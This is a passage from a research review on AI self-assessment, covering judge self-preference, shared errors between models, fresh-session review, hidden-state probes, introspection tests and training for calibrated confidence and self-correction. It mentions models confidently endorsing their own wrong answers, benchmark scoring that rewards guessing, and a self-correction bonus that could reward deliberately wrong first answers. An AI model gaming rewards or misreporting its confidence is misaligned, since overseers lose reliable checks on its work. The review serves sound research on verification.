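On MATH-500, seven of the eleven judges had no excess, and the 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B are based on only 20 wrong answers. On MMLU, seven of the eleven had a significant excess. Larger models tended to have a larger excess. The findings were similar, though noisier, when the substitute answer was wrong in the same way as the judge's. The remaining excess may therefore reflect a preference for the judge's own wording or line of argument, and not just for its conclusion.

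Some researchers suspect that models favour answers they recognise as their own. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference when the judge's own answer was wrong. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same setup, the preference reversed for two of the three judges and shrank to 6.5 points for the third. A model could both recognise and prefer a text because it seems familiar, without one causing the other.

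Telling a model that it wrote an answer has little effect on how it rates that answer. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) showed models identical text under different labels. Averaged over 40 model versions, answers labelled as the model's own scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale than answers labelled as another model's. The 34 versions compared on correction fixed every wrong answer under both labels, so the errors were too easy to show whether the label affects correction. Tsui measured a blind spot by placing the same error in either the model's turn or the user's. The small effect on ratings suggests that this blind spot has more to do with the format of the conversation than with claims about authorship.

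The evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before the verdict, and least often when they were reasoning models. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning had no consistent benefit and tended to increase self-preference in Qwen models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B gave their own answers higher win rates than the reference judgements did, and that their bias was not consistently smaller than that of ordinary models.

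### How independent another model is

A second model helps only to the extent that it doesn't make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do, using existing multiple-choice results for 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 on Stanford University's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

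Unrelated models might choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But other findings suggest that similarities between models also contribute. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on errors was about seven points higher for models from the same company and eight points higher for models with the same base architecture.

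More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. The HELM regression estimates that when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models one standard deviation above average, the figure is about 74%. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated a relationship between the models.

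Suppose a verifier checks an answer by solving the question itself, and accepts the answer only if the two match. The solver is right 60% of the time. The verifier confirms 90% of the right answers and is wrong on half of the questions that the solver got wrong. If its wrong answers match the solver's 60% of the time, it accepts 30% of the wrong answers, and 81.8% of accepted answers are right. If it instead picked its wrong answers at random from three wrong options, it would accept 17% of the solver's wrong answers, and 89.0% of accepted answers would be right. A model that rechecked its own work and repeated every answer would accept everything, so accuracy would stay at 60%. Shared errors therefore reduce the benefit of a second model, but most of the benefit remains in this example.

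Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared errors as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to shared errors, but a vote that counts weaker models equally can do worse than the best model even when errors aren't shared. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes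 as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because if the questions have four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Recent models seem to differ more when checking work than when answering test questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models decide whether work met written requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

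This is consistent with the leaderboard results, which measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, whereas the overlap figures measure how often they are wrong on the same items. The overlap may still be higher than chance would produce. If two verifiers each erred independently on a fifth of the items, both would be wrong on 11% of the items where at least one was wrong.

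### The same work in a fresh session

A model can also review its work in a new session, without the original conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, divided equally between code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) then gave the same work to models from other companies. The F1 score in the table combines the share of reported problems that matched a planted error with the share of planted errors that the reviewer found.

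| Reviewer | Reports that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6, same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Opus 4.6, new session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.6, new session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
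| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

Reviewing in a new session was barely better than reviewing once in the original session, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. It significantly outperformed only a second review in the same session, which mostly added false alarms. Song claimed a clear advantage for new sessions in the first version of the paper, but withdrew the claim after finding that results varied widely between runs (F1 scores of 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7% for the new session) and that the records of one same-session run might not be genuine model output.

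The scores in every row are low partly because of how the answers were marked. An automatic matcher compared locations and keywords, and it counted real but unplanted defects as false alarms. Tests with planted errors also can't show whether a fresh session helps a model notice mistakes it would naturally make. *Verification Mirage* used natural errors and a fresh context for every verdict, and the models it tested still accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average.

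No reviewer from another company scored significantly higher than Opus in a new session, but different models did find different errors. Two sessions with the same model both found 52 to 62% of the errors that either found, compared with 37 to 46% for sessions with different models. Opus had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 on code but a lower one on tutorials.

One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Opus found 64. The difference is significant, but GPT-5.4 may be better at finding these errors. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The 85 also comes from one of the better combinations of runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Opus reviews found 30.0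 to 42.7%, so even the weakest mixed pair did slightly better than the best Opus pair.

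## Signals inside the network, and whether outsiders can match them

A model that checks another model's solution sees only the text. The network that wrote the text also computed thousands of numbers for every token, and some of these may carry information about the answer that the text does not. If so, a model could have evidence about its own reliability that an outside reader lacks, even when its judgments of its own work are inaccurate.

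### How researchers train a probe

At each layer, a network represents every token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. To train a probe, researchers have the model solve many problems, mark its answers against a key, and save the hidden state at one chosen point, often the last token of the solution. They then find the weights that best predict the marks:

probability of a right answer = σ(w · h + b)

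Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The probe leaves the language model unchanged and adds at most one extra pass over the text.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in a small set of examples, so only its score on new problems is informative. A good score on those shows that a researcher with an answer key can extract information about correctness from the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses this information or could report it.

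### Answers in the middle of a chain

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed the answers that reasoning models state before they finish reasoning. They split each reasoning chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had Gemini 2.0 Flash find and grade the answer in each piece, and saved the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece.

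For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on grade-school maths (GSM8K), 0.84 on the harder MATH set and 0.67 on logic puzzles. On the two maths sets it was also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.05 or less. But it didn't always transfer to new material. A probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH, but only 0.69 on AIME problems, where its ECE was 0.25, and 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

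The researchers also tried to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. The probe was right about 65% of the time a tenth of the way through a piece, and 79% of the time at the end. Accuracy is a poor measure here because about 77% of the answers were correct, so always guessing "correct" would have done nearly as well as the probe did at the end. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence that the probe had learned something.

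Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to stop reasoning. On MATH, ending the chain at the first answer to which the probe gave a probability above 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. A threshold of 0.8 gave 87.4% accuracy, while stopping every chain after a fixed number of answers used a similar number of tokens and gave only about 82.5%. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use that information.

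The token savings are useful whatever explains them, but a probe that only recognised easy problems would also save tokens, by stopping early where the first answer is nearly always right.

### A large gap between activations and stated confidence

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, make a much bolder claim: that models internally detect their own errors while expressing confidence in them. They trained linear probes on 100 problems from MATH-500, reading the last token of each finished solution. They compared the probe for Qwen2.5-3B with other signals on 200 further problems:

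| Signal | AUROC | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.953 | one pass |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.823 | five solutions |
| P(True) | 0.721 | one query |
| Probability of the whole solution | 0.676 | none |
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 0.674 | one query |

The model rated its correct solutions 4.87 out of 5 on average and its wrong ones 4.55. In one example, a farmer's cows give 260 litres of milk a day, and the model calculated a week's milk as 260 × 30. It rated this solution 5 out of 5, while the probe estimated a 93% chance of an error.

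That example also shows a problem with the word "hidden". The model's rating didn't reflect the error, but anyone who reads the solution can see it, since a week doesn't have 30 days.

Qwen2.5-3B is also the most favourable case. The researchers tested probes for four other models on new problems, and these had AUROCs of 0.724, 0.737, 0.811 and 0.852. The highest figure in the paper, 0.977 for Qwen2.5-72B, comes from cross-validation within the 100 training problems, and the researchers used the same scores to choose which layer to probe. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC fell from 0.918 in cross-validation to 0.724 on new problems.

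The largest model also solved only 33% of the training problems, while the 3-billion-parameter version solved 53%. The researchers capped solutions at 512 or 1,024 tokens, so many of the larger model's solutions may have stopped before reaching an answer. A probe on the last token would then only need to detect that the text breaks off. This is a conjecture, but Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found this problem when rerunning a similar experiment with grade-school problems. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct, whereas with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the readable answers were correct.

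Yuan and colleagues support the idea of concealment with a comparison at the first reasoning step. A probe on that step's hidden state had an AUROC of 0.787, while a classifier trained on the step's text had 0.590. But the classifier uses only word frequencies, so it can't detect a flawed argument or a wrong sum. The hidden state also reflects the question, which wasn't in the classifier's input. The gap of about 0.2 may partly reflect these limits, so it doesn't show how much the text conceals.

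The paper also reports that the first step gives 98% of the performance of the full solution. That percentage is 0.787 divided by 0.800, the full-solution score on a smaller set of 89 problems, rather than by the 0.953 in the table.

### Recognising hard problems

A more direct test is to have the probe choose among several solutions to one problem. With 12 samples per problem, the results were:

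| | Random choice | Probe's choice | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

Across both models and three sample sizes, the probe's choice was on average 1.5 points better than a random one, and it never beat the vote. If an AUROC of 0.95 had held among solutions to the same problem, the probe would usually have picked a correct solution when there was one. Much of its score probably came from telling hard problems from easy ones, which doesn't help it choose between solutions to the same problem.

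Yuan and colleagues also compared the scores of right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong solutions, which left between 13 and 24 per model. Wrong solutions had higher error scores on average, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations for the four models in the paper's results, although its text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, 0.13 to 0.69 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.69. For the reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, right solutions had the higher error scores on average, though with only 14 problems this could easily be chance. The scores therefore probably contain some information about the individual solution, but far less than 0.95 suggests.

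Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why the usual score can't reveal this. The pairs of right and wrong solutions behind an AUROC come partly from the same problem and partly from different ones, so

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

where λ is the share of pairs from the same problem. A score based only on the question always gets 0.5 within problems. With one solution per problem, as in the main test by Yuan and colleagues, λ is zero and the overall figure contains no comparison within problems at all. Zhang and colleagues had several answers per problem, but with 3,380 answers to 491 MATH problems, nearly all pairs still compare different problems.

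Problem difficulty alone can produce high scores. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut got an AUROC of 0.873 from a measure of difficulty that ignored the reasoning. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts success from the first few tokens. At the fourth token, it scored 0.849 overall but 0.496, about chance, when comparing solutions to the same problem.

In a separate test, planned in advance, Bulut predicted whether two small models would succeed from facts about the question, such as its length, topic and official difficulty. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of the run raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The confidence interval for that gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Bulut also acknowledges that hidden states may be more informative where the model has already stated an intermediate answer, which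 is where Zhang and colleagues read them.

Kirin found clearer evidence that signals inside the network carry information about the individual attempt. The experiment used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for each token, on synthetic logic questions. A probe predicted whether an attempt would succeed from its first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second set of questions, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the probe. But given a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time.

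That figure comes from 73 pairs, and Kirin could not establish the same effect on grade-school maths or with a second version of the model. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens was a better text baseline than a word count. It did about as well as the probe, even when comparing attempts at the same question, so an outside reader could get much of the information from the text. Once several finished attempts were available, the probe added no measurable information beyond their rate of agreement.

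Length can also be a strong baseline. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested how well probes locate the point where reasoning goes wrong, and reported that two of them scored below a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs.

### Trying to use the signal

If activations register an error, changing them might prevent it. Yuan and colleagues tried this in several ways and largely failed. They subtracted the probe's "error" direction from the hidden states during generation, which raised accuracy by at most four points and, at the strongest setting, lowered Qwen2.5-3B's by six. Asking the models to revise their solutions lowered accuracy by three points, and revising only the wrong solutions raised it by just one. The worst method was blending in hidden states from a correct solution. An equal mix made Qwen2.5-3B's output incoherent, which reduced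 its accuracy from 65% to zero.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but the experiments don't quite establish that. Mixing the hidden states of two different texts may badly disrupt a network whether or not those states contain a useful signal. And if the probe mostly detects how hard a problem is, removing its direction would erase a sign of difficulty without making the problem any easier.

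Phan, Nguyen and colleagues had more success with a different direction in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the thinking of four open reasoning models. In 55 to 78% of the grade-school problems, the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their thinking, then gave the right final answer without mentioning a correction. This still happened when the researchers hid the question, so the models weren't simply solving the problem again from the start.

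The researchers averaged the hidden states over the final answers in these runs, subtracted the corresponding average for undisturbed runs, and called the difference a critique vector. The tokens most closely associated with it include "Wait", "wrongly" and "Nope". Adding the vector during generation raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also helped models find mistakes in solutions written by others, by about five points on one benchmark, though it sometimes led them to reject correct solutions.

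So a direction in the activations can influence error correction, which limits how far the negative result generalises. The vector's effect on natural errors is much less clear. Without planted errors, the models rarely gave a right answer after wrong thinking. R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its grade-school solutions and recovered in about one in nine of those. On ordinary MATH-500 problems, adding the vector changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. Qwen3-4B gained more on ordinary GSM8K problems, rising from 57.7% to 62.9%, but the same paper elsewhere reports 96% for that model on GSM8K, so something other than reasoning ability must have lowered the 57.7% score.

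### Predicting another model's mistakes

A probe could read real information about whether a model's answer is correct, but that information would not be privileged if another model could supply it too. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which MMLU questions each of them would answer correctly.

When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' work. Qwen is also the stronger model on this exam, scoring 83.5% against Llama's 78.3%, so knowing the subject mattered more than having written the answer. The researchers then removed the answers, and the predictors had to forecast success from the question alone. Llama forecast its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen forecast Llama's with 78.2%.

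The near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right and a predictor that always predicted "right" would score about the same. Neither figure shows that the predictors could identify the questions Llama would miss. If they couldn't, the comparison had no self-knowledge to detect. Xiao and colleagues report similar results for other models and for models without fine-tuning.

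Their more persuasive result comes from training an outsider, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models, including their questions, answers and marks. It then predicted whether Gemma3-27B's answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.865. An identical model trained only on Gemma's record scored 0.811, and Gemma's own P(True) scored 0.707. The comparison with P(True) is uneven because Gemma wasn't trained for the task. But the difference between the two trained predictors shows that other models' mistakes helped to predict Gemma's, as one would expect if models tend to fail on the same questions.

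An outsider can sometimes use activations too. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Large Language Models' Reasoning Paths via Correlation Matrix Rank*, multiply the hidden states of a problem's tokens by those of a solution's tokens to get a table showing how strongly each pair is related. Correct solutions tend to produce simpler tables, with a lower rank. Without any training, this difference distinguished right from wrong solutions with over 75% accuracy. The measure still worked when a different model read the solution and supplied the hidden states.

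### The disagreement test

Shared mistakes also make it hard to prove that self-knowledge is absent. Even if a model has private information, an outside probe could match it because the two models agree on most questions. Ashuach and colleagues designed their disagreement test to avoid this problem.

To predict Llama-3.1-8B's success on 10,000 trivia questions, researchers first have Llama answer them all and mark its answers. They then run each question through both Llama and Gemma-2-9B and save each model's hidden states at the question's last token. They train a separate probe on each model's states to predict whether Llama will be right, and test both probes only on held-out questions that one model got right and the other got wrong (1,588 for this pair). Gemma's success can't stand in for Llama's on these questions, so any advantage for Llama's probe suggests that Llama's states contain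 information specific to Llama.

Training still uses all kinds of questions, because if the probes were trained only on disagreements, Gemma's probe could learn to predict Gemma's success and reverse that prediction.

On three sets of factual questions, a model's own probe came out ahead by about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. In a version of the test that included the larger Qwen-3-32B, the three original models' advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The published figures imply that the AUROC of a model's own probe was only about 0.50 to 0.57 in that version. A model's activations may therefore contain private information about which facts it will recall, but that information was barely useful on these questions.

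The test may even overstate the advantage. If Gemma's activations contain private information about its own success, that information pushes Gemma's probe toward the wrong prediction on every question in the test, and the probe does worse than one based only on the question's difficulty.

The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. This pattern fits the idea that the advantage reflects recall of particular facts. Much of the information the probes used was less private to the model. When the researchers kept only the names and nouns in each question, the probes retained 54 to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets.

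In mathematics, there was no consistent advantage at any depth in the network. But these probes read the question before the model had written any of its solution, so they tested only predictions of success. The result doesn't rule out private information about a finished calculation.

### Two conditions for introspection

Some researchers have reported more positive evidence that models can observe their own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for such evidence. The first is privileged access, which means that a correct report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input. The second is that the report must come from second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations and doesn't merely act on them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever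 the size of its activations passed a threshold could be accurate and meet the first condition, but it would fail the second.

Singh and colleagues first re-examined work by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model is given example sentences with labels computed from its own activations and must predict the labels of new sentences. Models did this well, but the labels also followed the meaning of the sentences, such as whether they described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues trained the underlying probe on shuffled labels, so that it picked out an arbitrary direction in the activations, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. In another version of the task, a simple classifier that used only the initial representations of the input words matched or beat the models.

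In a second experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to predict the relative strength of a remembered fact and a false claim in the prompt. Llama 3-70B was right 46% and 54% of the time on two versions of this three-way task. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no indication that the prompt contained a conflict, scored 50% and 55%.

In the experiments reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers add a vector for some concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The test meets the condition of privileged access because the text is the same with and without the injection. The paper argues that models can report their states accurately, but do not do so consistently.

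Singh and colleagues suspected that models were only detecting that something was unusual, so they added trials with a strange prompt ("You are obsessed with X") and no injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced the original effect, with few false alarms on normal trials, but they also reported injected thoughts in response to the strange prompt. When the possible answers included "the prompt was manipulated", neither model could reliably tell a strange prompt from an injection.

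This undermines the claim that models detect injections as such, but it doesn't show that they lack self-monitoring, because a system might register an unusual internal state without knowing its source. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that determining whether models meet the second condition will require evidence about the mechanism. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) begins to provide such evidence. It kept the visible text fixed, altered hidden states at different positions, and identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an alteration and which position it reports.

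None of these experiments involved asking models whether their reasoning was right. Even if they showed convincingly that a model can detect an injected concept, they would not show whether it can detect its own multiplication errors.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Researchers can also test privileged access by training two models on the same evidence about one of them. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that after this training, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. The effect appeared only on simple tasks and disappeared when the behaviour involved longer responses, and the training did not improve performance on related tests of self-knowledge. The paper suggests that a model may predict its behaviour by simulating what it would do, which would be privileged access without inspecting its own states.

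Even an advantage of this kind should be interpreted carefully. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself. It tested 21 open models on their knowledge of language, accounted for how similar each pair was, and concluded that the models fail to introspect about that knowledge.

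In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues applied the test to a much wider range of behaviour. An AI agent searched models' responses to real user prompts for anything unexpected, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30. The researchers used thousands of such experiments to build yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour.

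Researchers trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions about Qwen, and separately trained both on questions about Llama. Because both models learned from the same examples, one with privileged access to itself should have outperformed the other on questions about itself, but neither did. All four trained models approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the transcript and the question.

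Reading activations didn't help an outsider either. Opus predicted the effect of edits on Gemma-3-27B with an AUROC of 0.814 from the transcript alone, and 0.808 to 0.812 with any of three tools that describe a model's activations. The tools' output often included the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

These questions concern the causes of behaviour, which is a harder subject than whether an answer is right, and other results conflict with the negative finding. Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues did find privileged access with the same two models, in a narrower task where the edit always removed a planted hint. *Looking Inward* had found no privileged access for hints, though with different models. The effect may be fragile, or both models may need to learn how the target generally behaves before private information can give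 one of them an advantage. They would need few examples to learn this for a narrow task, but 23,944 may not be enough for behaviour as varied as real users provoke.

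## Training models to assess themselves

Few of the models in the experiments so far were rewarded during training for judging themselves well. They may assess themselves poorly because they lack the necessary information, or because ordinary training never taught them to use it. Training experiments can help distinguish between these explanations. If changing the reward makes a model much better at assessing itself on new material, the model already had the information. But the same training can also make the model better at solving problems, so researchers have to separate the two gains.

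### What ordinary training rewards

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by answering and none by declining, so it should always answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers reviewed, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". The researchers made a similar case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, May 2026).

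In an example from "Why Language Models Hallucinate", DeepSeek-V3 was asked for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, all wrong. The disagreement was a clear sign of uncertainty, but the model answered every time.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

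p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 and should decline. At t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, and the same model expects 0.6 and should answer. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not train models under both scoring systems to see whether the guessing stopped. Their remedy also depends on a model being uncertain when it is wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain, which would work for the birthday. But a model that is certain of a wrong answer will give it under any finite penalty.

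Models still volunteer little uncertainty. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so hedging distinguished the two only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). The study did not ask the models how sure they were, so it did not measure how well they could report their uncertainty when asked.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with an answer key gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their version, the model also states a confidence q, and the reward includes a Brier penalty:

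reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The model's expected reward depends on the confidence it states:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, which gives the model an incentive to report its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², so the model also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right.

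The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, whereas an answer with an honest 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. With the correctness term added, the absurd answer scores 0 and the honest one averages 0.49. A logarithmic penalty would also reward honest probabilities, but for an answer with a 50% chance of being right it averages 0.69, more than the 0.5 average from the correctness term, so the absurd answer would again score higher.

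Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions that came with eight paragraphs of text. They varied whether the text included both, one or neither of the two paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, covering trivia, maths, science and everyday reasoning.

| | Accuracy: HotpotQA | Accuracy: other sets | AUROC: HotpotQA | AUROC: other sets | Brier: HotpotQA | Brier: other sets | ECE: HotpotQA | ECE: other sets |
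|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Calibration reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

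With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence became useless. Its AUROC was 0.50, and its Brier score and ECE both equaled the share of wrong answers. A model that states 100% confidence every time gets the same scores.

The calibration reward fixed this on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy, so it improved the model's self-assessment rather than its problem-solving. Most of the improvement, though, came from the model learning its average accuracy. Stating 62.1% confidence for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.235, not far above the 0.21 the model achieved. The probability of the answer's tokens, which is available from the ordinary model without extra work, ranked answers slightly better than the stated confidence did. A model can also rank its answers fairly well on these questions by noticing that a paragraph is missing, without judging its reasoning.

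The results on other subjects are more encouraging. The trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for answer probability and 0.58 for a separate classifier trained on the ordinary model's graded answers. Training cut the calibration error by about half, to 0.21, which is still large.

When the model was trained on maths, the calibration reward alone raised its AUROC on maths to 0.67. Adding a warm-up on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis raised this to 0.78, the same as the separate classifier. But the model given the warm-up answered 43.8% of questions in other subjects correctly, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

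Training improved calibration much more than prompting did. Asking the ordinary HotpotQA model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip that reasoning.

Later studies found that such training can produce well-calibrated confidence that gives little information about individual answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) describes a model trained with another calibration method, DCPO, whose confidence clustered around its average accuracy on the reading test DROP. Its ECE was only 2.3%, but its AUROC was about 0.59. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that trained models, including ones trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, used the same few confidence values for right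 and wrong answers. It attributes this to having the model write its confidence as text, and trains a separate numerical output instead. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number but also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe SCoRe, an early success in training self-correction, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had a Gemini model answer a problem, told it that there might be an error, and had it answer again.

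Simpler methods had failed. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on pairs of wrong and right answers, it learned to make few changes. When they added pairs in which both answers were right, it stopped correcting its answers altogether. The model also got better at fixing a stored set of first answers but worse at fixing new ones it produced. Similarly, models in other experiments caught planted errors but missed natural ones. Reinforcement learning on the second answer also failed, because a model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

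SCoRe therefore works in two stages. It first trains the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. It then trains both, adding a bonus to the second answer's score of α × (second score − first score). Correcting a wrong answer earns α extra points, and spoiling a right one loses α. The researchers recommend an α above 1, which gives the model an incentive to get the first answer wrong, since correcting it earns 1 + α in total and being right twice earns only 2. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this, as its first-answer accuracy in maths was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

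The last two columns below give shares of all problems.

| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
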